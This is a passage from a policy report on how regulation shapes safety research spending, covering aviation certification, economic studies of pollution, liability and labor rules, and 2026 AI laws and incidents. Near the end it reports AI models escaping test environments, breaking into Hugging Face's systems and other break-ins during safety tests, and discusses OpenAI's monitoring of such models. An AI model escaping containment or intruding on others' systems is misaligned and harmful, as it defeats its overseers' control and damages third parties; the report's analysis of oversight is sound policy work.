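The FAA moved in the opposite direction for small aircraft, those with up to 19 passenger seats. Its old rules prescribed many design details. Manufacturers and the FAA came to think that these rules made it too expensive to add modern safety equipment, so owners kept flying old aircraft with old instruments. One example of such equipment is the angle-of-attack indicator, which can warn a pilot that the wings are about to lose lift. Loss of control is the leading cause of fatal accidents in small aircraft, and the FAA had already made these indicators easier to install in 2014.

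New rules that took effect in August 2017 state the safety result a design must achieve and let manufacturers meet it through industry standards that the FAA accepts. The rules for software have loosened too. Makers of electronics for small aircraft and drones have been working with regulators on alternatives to DO-178C, which adds significantly to cost and development time, according to *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020). One industry standard covers ways to keep complex software safe while it runs, such as having a simpler program take over if the complex one malfunctions.

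There is little evidence on what the 2017 change achieved. Most small aircraft in use are older than the new rules, so any effect on accidents will appear slowly. It will also be hard to separate from the effects of better training and cheaper electronics. Nobody seems to have measured whether manufacturers now spend more on safety equipment. Rogers's finding that looser rules led to more and better medical devices makes an improvement plausible, but it is indirect evidence.

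### Did certification make flying safe?

Flying became far safer as certification grew more demanding. US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. But the estimates behind the Concorde standard suggest that safer aircraft systems can't be the main reason. If system faults caused only a tenth of severe accidents in the 1960s, eliminating all of them would have reduced the accident rate by 10%. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes, such as more reliable engines, better pilot training and better air traffic control.

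This calculation slightly understates the effect of regulation, because governments also certify engines and license pilots. It also doesn't account for how much aircraft have changed. The FAA began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982 so that adding more critical systems wouldn't lead to more accidents. Certification may have helped most by letting manufacturers use much more complicated technology without making flying more dangerous.

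Airlines' fear of losing passengers seems to be a weaker explanation. The European Union banned Lion Air from its airspace from 2007 to 2016, yet in 2011 the airline was growing fast enough to place Boeing's largest order to date. Its customers may have had few alternatives, but they clearly didn't abandon it. Insurers can charge more to an airline with a bad record, which gives it a reason to improve, but a new aircraft model has no record to judge.

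Accident investigation is probably the most important alternative explanation. Investigators recover flight data, publish the causes of a crash and recommend changes for every airline that flies the same model. The Lion Air crash shows how much such information can matter. The day before, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew switch it off. The captain's report didn't mention the switches they had used, so the next crew didn't learn the solution.

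Regulators rely on investigators to find out what needs to change, and they can enforce changes that investigators can only recommend. Almost every country with a large airline industry has both, so researchers would struggle to separate their effects. The record is therefore better evidence for the whole system of certification, investigation and enforcement than for certification alone.

### What AI lacks

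An aircraft manufacturer can calculate the risk of a catastrophe because it knows how often the parts fail and can show that some of them fail independently. An AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates. A second copy run as a backup doesn't help much, because both copies are likely to make the same mistake. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. By that test, a company that used one AI model to monitor another, similar one might have no backup.

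The calculation also leaves out sabotage and other deliberate acts, and the FAA considers it infeasible to quantify pilots' mistakes. Much of the danger from AI comes from people who deliberately misuse it, and nobody can calculate from a model's properties how often they will succeed. A regulator who set a numerical limit on AI risk, as the AI Futures Project has proposed, would have to rely much more on judgment than the FAA does.

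The one-in-a-billion limit would also not be strict enough for a very widely used model. If people used the model for 50 billion hours a year, a catastrophe that happened once in a billion hours would happen 50 times a year.

DO-178C may look like a better guide, since it doesn't require a failure rate. Like DO-178C, an AI law could require more checks where a failure would do more harm, or require someone other than the developer to do them. Traceability would be much harder to copy, because engineers can't link each of the billions of numbers inside a large AI model to a written requirement. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) found major incompatibilities between the standard and software that learns from data. It concluded that such software could still meet the requirements for Level D, which covers failures that would do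 only minor harm.

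## How research spending responded to regulation in other industries

Economists have better data on how pollution rules, product liability, fuel taxes and labor law affected research than on the effects of aircraft certification. The data bear on whether regulation raises an industry's total research spending, whether it moves research from one subject to another, and whether it drives companies out. These are separate questions because a rule could raise safety research at every company that stays in the market and still reduce the industry's total if enough companies left.

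Many of the studies count patents because companies rarely publish what they spend on each kind of research. Patents show what a company invented and chose to protect, so they are only a rough guide to its research spending.

### Pollution rules and research budgets

*Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) compared what 24 US manufacturing industries spent on pollution control and on research from 1975 to 1991. Industries that spent more on pollution control spent less on research. High-tech industries generally spend less on pollution control, though, so this doesn't show that the rules reduced research.

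Jaffe and Palmer followed each industry over time, controlling for its size, government research funding and changes that affected all industries in the same year. When an industry's pollution-control costs rose by 10%, its research spending rose by about 1.5% soon afterwards. At that rate, doubling those costs would raise research spending by about 11%.

Individual industries differed widely from the average. Research spending clearly rose with pollution-control costs in a third of the industries and clearly fell in one, fabricated metal products. In one group of chemical industries, the effect was positive when Jaffe and Palmer used the previous year's costs and negative when they used the average of the previous five years. These results don't show which industry AI would resemble.

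The number of successful patent applications didn't change measurably. The extra research may have produced few inventions, or inventions that other companies patented. The patent office also sorts patents by technology, so if General Motors invents a digital controller for fuel injection, the patent probably counts toward the electronics industry. Jaffe and Palmer therefore regard the patent figures as a crude measure.

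Pollution-control costs are also an imperfect measure of how strict a rule is. High costs could mean that the rule is strict or that companies responded to it badly. A very strict rule could lower the measured costs by closing the dirtiest plants. The figures also cover only pollution from factories. They leave out rules about products, such as emission limits for new cars, and a release condition for AI would be a rule of that kind.

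Another reason not to apply the 1.5% directly to AI is that most of what an AI company did to comply with a testing rule would itself be safety spending, whereas a filter on a factory chimney counts as a pollution cost, not as research. Any increase like the one Jaffe and Palmer measured would be in addition to this compliance spending.

### Can strict rules pay for themselves?

In 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, suggested that strict environmental rules could help a country's companies compete abroad by making them innovate. One of Porter's examples was DuPont, which developed a less harmful substitute when governments phased out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. This idea became known as the Porter hypothesis, and Jaffe and Palmer distinguish three versions of it:

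- In the narrow version, only certain rules encourage innovation, mainly those that set a result and let companies choose how to reach it.
- In the weak version, rules lead companies to look for cheaper ways to comply, but the companies still end up worse off than they would be without the rules.
- In the strong version, companies normally overlook some profitable ideas. A new rule makes them look harder, and what they find can be worth more than the cost of complying.

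The increase in research fits the weak version. It could also fit the strong one, because industry totals don't show whether the new research made money or replaced more profitable projects. Jaffe and Palmer couldn't test the narrow version, since nearly all US environmental rules of the time prescribed methods as well as results. Studies that measure compliance costs directly generally find that savings from innovation offset only part of those costs.

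Some of the safety work required of AI companies may pay for itself. Boeing's cuts to testing on the 737 MAX show that a large company can pass up cheap safety work that would have been in its own interest. Safeguards that protect people other than the customer are less likely to pay for themselves, because customers pay little for them.

Regulation can also discourage research on cheaper ways to comply. Jaffe and Palmer cite an argument from 1978 that companies may hesitate to develop better pollution controls if they expect the regulator to respond with stricter limits. An AI company that invented a better test for dangerous abilities might expect the regulator to make it compulsory. A legislature could reduce this worry by fixing the requirements for several years, but the rules might then fall behind the technology.

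### Liability helps up to a point

Lawsuits over dangerous products affect research too. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) examines how the liability costs of US manufacturers related to their research and new products. Higher liability costs went with more innovation when costs were low to moderate, but with less when they were very high. For the average company, liability raised research intensity (usually measured as research spending divided by sales) by 15%.

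The simple model of a safety budget produces the same pattern. Suppose the invented company's release is worth $250 million before safety costs. As the amount it could lose in an accident rises from $1 billion to about $4.5 billion, its safety spending rises from nothing to $150 million. If the potential loss is any larger, safety spending and expected losses together exceed the value of the release, so the company cancels the release and spends nothing on safety.

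Viscusi and Moore found a closer link with research on products than with research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. But companies that launch many new products may also attract more lawsuits, so some of the relationship could run the other way. The data cover only 1980 to 1984. The 15% also isn't an estimate of extra safety spending, because a company can do more product research without making its products safer.

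### Fuel prices and cleaner cars

Economists have clearer evidence that policy changes what companies work on. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied car patents from 1986 to 2005. It classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as "clean" and those for combustion engines as "dirty." To exclude trivial inventions, it counted only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan.

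Fuel taxes changed at different times in different countries, and each company depended on some countries more than others. A tax increase in Japan should matter more to Toyota than to General Motors. Aghion and colleagues calculated a separate fuel price for each of 3,412 companies and individual inventors, giving more weight to countries where that company or inventor had patented more before 1986. Because the weights came from earlier years, a company's later research couldn't affect them.

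When a company faced a 10% higher fuel price, it applied for about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. The effect on the total depends on the starting mix of clean and dirty patents. Companies applied for about 10 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones in the 1980s, and 60 for every 100 by 2005. The table applies the same percentages to both mixes.

| Mix of patents | Clean, before and after a 10% price rise | Dirty, before and after | Total, before and after |
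|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 10 → 11 | 100 → 94 | 110 → 105 |
| 2005 | 60 → 66 | 100 → 94 | 160 → 160 |

The same shift would have cut total patents by about 4% in the 1980s and left them unchanged in 2005. AI is closer to the 1980s mix because safety is a small part of its research. If a rule raised safety research and reduced capability research by similar percentages, total research would fall.

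Aghion and colleagues also found that companies tend to keep developing the kind of technology they already know. A company with 10% more past dirty patents applied for about 5% more new dirty patents, but only about 1% more clean ones. AI companies may behave similarly, since their staff, software and data centers are mostly set up to make models more capable. If so, a rule would have a small effect at first and a larger one once companies had built up safety teams.

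The size of the fuel price effect is less certain than its direction. One alternative method gave similar results, but another showed no clear effect on clean patents and an implausibly large one on dirty patents. Research on more efficient combustion engines, which Aghion and colleagues counted as dirty, didn't clearly rise or fall. This research is the closest match to AI work that makes a model both safer and more useful, and the effect of a rule on such work would be similarly hard to predict.

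### Standards that companies can see coming

A release condition is a requirement, unlike a fuel tax, which raises a price. Aghion and colleagues found no effect from rules on exhaust emissions, which they measured with an index. But the index covered local air pollutants, which a carmaker can reduce without giving up the combustion engine.

*Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh, 2025) looked instead at standards for fuel economy and greenhouse gases, using patents from 2000 to 2016. In 2009, for example, the European Union set a standard meant to cut new cars' average emissions by about 15% between 2008 and 2015. The United States announced tougher targets a year later.

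Earlier studies had found no reliable effect from carbon dioxide standards for cars. Rozendaal and Vollebergh thought the standards had been too weak to constrain carmakers, or that researchers had looked at the wrong time. Carmakers learn about a target years before it takes effect, so they may finish much of the research before then. The new study therefore measured how far the average carmaker's new cars were above the latest announced target. If new cars emitted 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer and the target was 130, the measure would be 30. If they emitted 125, it would be zero.

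With this measure, tougher standards consistently led to more clean patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh attribute the effect to electric and hydrogen cars, which replace the combustion engine. They found no evidence that the standards reduced dirty patents.

A possible reason is that a higher fuel price makes every combustion car more expensive to drive, so carmakers gain less from improving one. But a standard for average emissions lets a carmaker keep selling profitable combustion cars as long as it sells enough clean ones. A safety requirement for AI could likewise add safety research without reducing capability research. The same concern arises in Gan's race model when a safety share is required without a limit on capability research.

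Like much policy research, the study has few separate changes to compare, because the main standards tightened in Europe and the United States at almost the same time. Anything else that made electric cars more attractive around 2010 could therefore account for part of the effect.

Other work supports the general finding. According to *The impact of environmental policy on clean innovation* (2021), from the International Monetary Fund, tighter climate policies since the early 1990s led to noticeably more clean innovation, usually within two to three years. Emission limits, trading schemes and research subsidies each had an effect. A Swedish working paper, *Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies* (2026), found more solar innovation where energy prices and public research support were higher, but no effect from subsidies to consumers. These results are for inventions, and it is unknown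 whether budgets moved by the same percentages.

If companies respond when a legislature announces an AI law, comparing the years before and after it takes effect will miss part of the change. Carmakers had cheaper options than inventing new technology, such as persuading customers to buy smaller cars, and needed breakthroughs only when those options weren't enough. Similarly, an AI company that could pass a safety test by adding a simple filter would have no reason to start a research program.

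### What new research displaces

If a company does more research on one subject, it may do less on another, which economists call crowding out. Popp and Newell examined this for alternative energy, such as solar power and fuel cells, in *Where does energy R&D come from?* (2012). They found no sign that increases in energy research drew money away from industries that did none. Within companies, however, patents of other kinds tended to fall as energy patents rose.

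An earlier version, Popp and Newell (2009), covers 31 companies with alternative energy patents between 1970 and 1999. Each additional energy patent was associated with roughly one fewer patent on something else, which would mean complete displacement, but this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the calculation. Popp and Newell found no displacement among 13 companies working on car technology, though they had less data for these companies and less confidence in the result.

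Among the 12 oil refiners in the sample, oil refining made up a smaller share of patents in years when alternative energy made up a larger share. Between 1973 and 1987, the share for drilling wells also fell. Some of this is automatic, because shares have to add up to 100%. Still, the pattern suggests that alternative energy research mostly replaced research on producing fossil fuels, which is what a supporter of clean energy would want.

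Such displacement could happen because a company lacks the money for every worthwhile project, or because it has the money but its old projects have become less profitable. The 2009 version found a hint of a money shortage, since companies with higher sales later applied for more patents. The published abstract concludes that the displacement happened because companies chose the most profitable research, not because they lacked funds.

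Companies shifted their research toward alternative energy because higher energy prices made it more attractive. A safety requirement wouldn't necessarily make capability research less profitable. If money were the only limit, an AI company could meet the requirement by raising more money, without cutting its other research. But AI companies also need chips, which they contract for years ahead, so safety work seems more likely to displace other research in the first year or two of a rule than later, when they can order more chips.

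Skilled researchers may remain scarce for some time. Jaffe and Palmer note that the supply of research resources is hard to increase quickly, so more research in regulated industries may mean less elsewhere. If a rule led all the leading AI companies to hire safety specialists at once, part of the extra spending would go to higher salaries, and some specialists would come from universities and nonprofits.

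The most direct evidence that a regulation displaced research comes from Austria. In a 2003 survey that Popp and Newell cite, most companies said they had canceled or postponed other research to do more environmental research after new limits on volatile organic compounds, a group of air pollutants. Their answers depend on managers' memories, and managers who dislike a rule have a reason to emphasize its drawbacks. But because these companies were responding to a requirement, their experience is more relevant to mandatory safety investment before release than companies' responses to prices are.

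Whether society loses from crowding out depends on which research companies cut. Other inventors cited the alternative energy patents more often than the same companies' other patents, which suggests the energy patents were more useful. But they didn't seem more valuable than the patents they were most likely to replace. An AI company could cut work on a slightly better chatbot or on a medical tool. A rule that specified only the amount of safety work would leave that choice to the company.

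### A rule that starts at 50 employees

The clearest evidence that regulation can reduce innovation comes from French labor law. Once a company has 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied how these requirements affected innovation, using tax records and patents for about 182,000 companies from 1994 to 2007.

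Larger companies were generally more likely to have a patent, but the share with one dropped suddenly just below 50 employees. If a company with 48 employees invented a successful product, it would have to hire more people and take on the duties that begin at 50 employees, which would reduce its profit. Some companies seem to have avoided inventing anything for this reason.

Companies just below the threshold could differ from others for unrelated reasons, so Aghion and colleagues also tested how companies responded when foreign demand grew for products they already exported. A French company has little control over, say, how many cars China imports from other countries. Larger companies generally responded to growing demand with more new patents than smaller ones did, but companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than expected for their size.

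Aghion and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole economy using a model in which the labor rules work like a tax on the profits of companies with more than 50 employees. The number of patents rises with company size about 5% more slowly above that threshold than below it, the same slowdown that a 2.6% tax on profits would cause in the model. They estimate that the rules reduce total innovation by 5.7%.

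The 5% difference is very uncertain because it is smaller than its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate may be off by chance. In the working version, which put the loss at 5.8%, Aghion and colleagues drew thousands of possible values for the tax, and the middle half gave losses between 1.3% and 10.5%. The evidence that companies just below the threshold hold back is much stronger than the estimate for the whole economy.

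The rules also had no visible effect on radical inventions, which Aghion and colleagues identified by how often later patents cited them or how new their wording was. A company that will cross the threshold anyway has a reason to aim for a large gain, because a small one wouldn't cover the cost of the new duties.

Some AI rules might apply only to companies above a certain size, or to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. By the same logic, companies would keep some models just below the threshold, which could be useful if it separated safer models from more dangerous ones. But a company that crossed the threshold would have a reason to go well beyond it. The rule might then discourage small improvements while doing little to stop the biggest jumps in capability, which are probably the riskiest.

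The French result is consistent with the findings on pollution and liability, because the rules gave companies different reasons to change their research. Companies could use research to reduce pollution or avoid lawsuits, but a French company could use it to escape the cost of a works council only by replacing workers. Aghion and colleagues found that the French rules did shift innovation toward labor-saving automation.

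### Small companies and exit

There is less evidence on whether regulation drives companies out of the market. Jaffe and Palmer's industry totals can't show how many companies closed. In Aghion and colleagues' model of France, about four fifths of the lost innovation comes from companies that stay in business but innovate less, and only about a tenth comes from a decline in innovation by new companies. The figure for new companies is also an output of the model rather than a count of companies that never started.

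Rules with a large fixed cost are harder on small companies. If the required tests for a new AI model cost $20 million (an invented figure), that would be 0.2% of Anthropic's 2025 expenses, but more than 6% of what MiniMax spent in the first nine months of that year. The French works council budget, by contrast, grows with a company's payroll. Small companies also find it harder to raise money for research, according to studies that Popp and Newell review, so they are more likely to pay for compliance by cutting other projects.

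Medical devices fit the same pattern, since many more companies entered the market for the first time after the FDA loosened its rules. It isn't obvious that more entry would be better for AI. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race model, each company puts a larger share of its resources into safety when it has fewer competitors. But a small group of companies would find it easier to raise prices and influence the regulator. To avoid this, a legislature could pay for part of the testing at small companies or make the requirements depend on how dangerous a model is.

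### How these rules differ from a release condition

None of these rules lets a regulator hold back an individual product until it is safe enough. Liability applies after a product has caused harm. A fuel tax makes a car less attractive but doesn't ban it. A carmaker can sell a heavily polluting model under a standard for average emissions if its other cars make up for it. The French rules don't regulate products. A release condition could be more powerful than any of these rules, because a company earns nothing from its model until it meets the condition.

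The evidence that rules change the direction of research is fairly strong, since studies of different policies and technologies mostly agree. It suggests that a binding release condition would raise safety's share of AI research. The evidence on the total amount of research is mixed. Pollution costs and moderate liability were associated with more research, while very high liability and the French labor rules were associated with less.

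## What AI laws and incidents have done to safety spending so far

The AI laws that apply to leading companies in December 2026 mostly require them to publish how they manage risk. None sets a minimum for safety spending or requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. The largest known shift of resources toward safety in 2026 followed an accident at OpenAI.

### The laws on the books

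California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release the model.

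The only condition on release is that the company publish that report, whatever it contains. California can't block the model, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The hypothetical company that loses $100 million in profit for each month of delay would lose that much in about seven hours of delay.

California nearly made safety a condition of release in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. FPF's *California's SB 53* describes the later law, SB 53, as a pared-down successor. Legislators also removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the state's attorney general write rules on its main definitions.

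New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 that banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped the ban. The remaining disclosure duty is much like California's and can't stop a release either. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a third law of this kind. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach on the grounds that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

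Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce the largest risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these process requirements, and companies that sign it agree to send regulators a safety report on each model. Companies don't need approval to launch a model, but the European Commission can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

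The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue. OpenAI took in $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, so at that rate its largest possible fine would be about $740 million, enough to affect its budget.

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but the government has already stopped a release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security and used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of the public launch, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. This power can keep a model off the market, but it gives companies little guidance on what safety work to pay for, because an export-control order isn't a published safety standard they can prepare to meet.

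### Who would have to act to stop a release

Three federal bills and a draft from Anthropic would create a more regular procedure for keeping dangerous models off the market. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills, which would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. None has passed. The table shows what would have to happen before the government could block a model.

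| Proposal | What it would take to stop a release |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Nothing, because the company can't release the model until it has approval |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary judges the model unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | The government uses its power to block a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department persuades a federal court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

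MONITOR would work like the 1962 drug amendments, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay releases. The other three would work like the 1938 drug law, so releases would go ahead if the regulator was slow.

FRONTIER began as a bipartisan bill in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with lighter duties for smaller developers. The revised version is the least prescriptive of the three bills.

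On paper, SAFE would change budgets the most. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before the companies used them internally. A company can avoid an ordinary release condition by keeping a model for its own use, and this earlier testing would close that gap. The government could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. The sponsors' outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

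Anthropic's draft would make it hardest to stop a release. A court could block one only if the risk involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). The court would decide "without deference" to the government or the evaluators. It would have to weigh how a block would harm the company, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell it to weigh the harm from allowing the release. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state laws.

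### A spending floor in a California bill

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced SB 27, which may be the first serious bill to set a minimum for safety spending. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the minimum would apply to the largest AI companies and cover both safety and security. The bill would also cap the share of compute these companies use for AI research and development. In Gan's race model, a safety share reduced the risk far more when combined with a limit on capability research.

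The cap would apply from April 1, 2027 to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous 12 months and have trained at least one very large model. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also describes a waiting period during which a company could sell a new model, evaluate it and use it for safety work, but couldn't use it to automate AI research. A release condition does the reverse, restricting sales but not the model's internal use for AI research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, so they aren't neutral.

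A companion bill, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53 by placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Neither AB 1 nor its companion is law, and Congress could override both. A federal draft called the Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### What has changed under the disclosure laws

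Companies have produced more safety documents. The AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it concluded the frameworks had "weak teeth." Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. Mistral, the only European company, came last, even though the EU has some of the strictest rules.

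The grades are poor evidence about budgets because they average expert opinions on practices such as whistleblower protection and the military use of AI, and don't measure spending. A company's grade can fall even as its safety team grows, if reviewers hold its more dangerous models to a higher standard. The grades also can't show what companies would have done without the laws.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. SB 53 may have given them a small reason to do so, because it can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, which makes a specific promise riskier to publish than a vague one. This is speculation, though, and Anthropic blamed competition and a lack of effective regulation when it dropped its pledge.

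In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation could test the law. If California doesn't act on a well-founded complaint of this kind, companies will have little reason to spend money on keeping such promises.

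The most detailed study of SB 53's first year is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 authors that the Carnegie Endowment published in November. The report explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets the state check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. It treats the law as a first step, and is more a guide to implementing the law than a measurement of its effects.

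SB 53 also didn't cover the most serious incident of its first year, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the narrower scope a mistake.

No published study seems to have compared a company's safety spending before and after any of these laws. SB 53 requires companies to describe their safety practices but not what they spend on them, so its reports won't allow that comparison either.

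### What compliance costs

Official cost estimates don't help much. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average "high-risk" AI system costing €170,000, or about 4%. That estimate was for products such as software that screens job applicants, and it can't simply be scaled up to a model that costs billions to train.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander made a rough estimate of what laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would cost the developers of leading models in 2025. The main expense would be testing whether a model can attack infrastructure or help someone build a biological weapon. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries,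 he assumed that OpenAI could do the same work for $25 million. He expected the company's next major model to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most about a thousandth to that cost.

That training cost looks too high for a single model, since OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026. If a model cost $5 billion to train, the same $25 million of tests would add 0.5%. For MiniMax, $25 million would have been 8% of its total spending in the first nine months of 2025, but a company that small would fall below SB 53's revenue threshold.

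People at AI companies gave Alexander a more important correction, which was that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff time and delay. They suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. For a model that costs $25 billion to train, that is $250 million, ten times the cost of the tests. If delay costs $100 million a month, a two-week delay alone would cost about $46 million, nearly twice the test budget.

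Alexander was mainly arguing that safety laws wouldn't end the United States' lead over China. If American companies could train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 1% or 2% increase in costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times. He thought the next round of demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%, but acknowledged that he could be wrong by a factor of ten.

The estimate is reassuring for people who worry about the cost of regulation, but less so for people who hope regulation will increase safety budgets. If a law makes a company buy $25 million worth of tests, it moves at most that much into safety work, and less if the company already ran some of the tests. The other nine tenths of the 1%, such as lawyers' fees and lost sales, may make the law expensive without making the model safer.

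### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for offensive hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, internal tests of an unreleased model called Astra gave such strong results that OpenAI couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its safety framework.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. Meanwhile, the company secured its research systems and ran smaller training jobs to test its safeguards. In its August 18 announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of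 cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also promised more monitoring and more research on making models behave as intended. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described this as a shift of resources toward safety.

OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models again in September, after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment (*OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, TechSpot, 2026).

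The August pause shows that a leading company can move chips and staff within weeks, but it doesn't show how much money OpenAI gave up. The company could use idle chips for other work, and Altman still expected to release new models soon, with the delay affecting only later ones. But the pause came at an inconvenient time. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reported that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and that its slow revenue growth had disappointed some investors.

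### What the 20% measures

OpenAI's new system monitors reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It should raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that this would use about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored, and said it wouldn't bill customers for the monitoring.

As 刘 explains, OpenAI's 20% figure refers to monitored inference, the computing a model does when it produces text or takes actions, and it varies considerably between tasks. During reinforcement learning, a model first makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the company then uses more compute to adjust the model. The figure leaves out the compute for that adjustment, as well as ordinary customer use and all salaries, so it is very different from spending 20% of the company's budget on safety. It is also unrelated to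 the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023.

The effect on the whole company depends on how much of its compute the monitoring covers, which OpenAI hasn't published. The table shows three hypothetical cases, based on the $50 billion OpenAI is expected to spend on compute in 2026.

| Share of all compute that is monitored inference | Extra compute for monitoring, as a share of the total | Cost per year |
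|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $0.5 billion |
| 10% | 2% | $1 billion |
| 25% | 5% | $2.5 billion |

Even the lowest of these costs is 20 times Alexander's $25 million for testing and about twice the $246 million that 6% of Anthropic's research compute would have cost in 2025. So the monitoring could be one of the largest safety expenses at any AI company, even though it would take only 1% or 2% of OpenAI's compute.

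The overhead could also limit the research it applies to. If OpenAI had a fixed number of chips for monitored inference, it could now run only about 83% as much inference as before (1 ÷ 1.2).

### Did fear of the law play a part?

OpenAI attributed the pause to the break-in and to Astra's abilities, but it had other reasons to be careful. Commerce had stopped Fable 5 in June and restricted OpenAI's Sol model, so the company knew that the government could keep its products off the market. Congress was considering FRONTIER. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits from families who alleged that its chatbot had contributed to suicides, and a break-in at another company could lead to claims for damages. It also risked a fine of up to $1 million under SB 53 if it ignored the risk thresholds in its own framework, though that was a minor threat to a company losing billions.

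Anthropic's case suggests that these legal threats weren't enough by themselves. Anthropic was subject to the same state laws, and one of its models had already been suspended. The company had also disclosed three break-ins by its own models during safety tests in July, yet in August it said it didn't need to slow down. The most likely explanation for the difference is that OpenAI's accident was worse and that Astra might have crossed a threshold OpenAI had set for itself. But this compares only two companies, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how its managers weighed these reasons.

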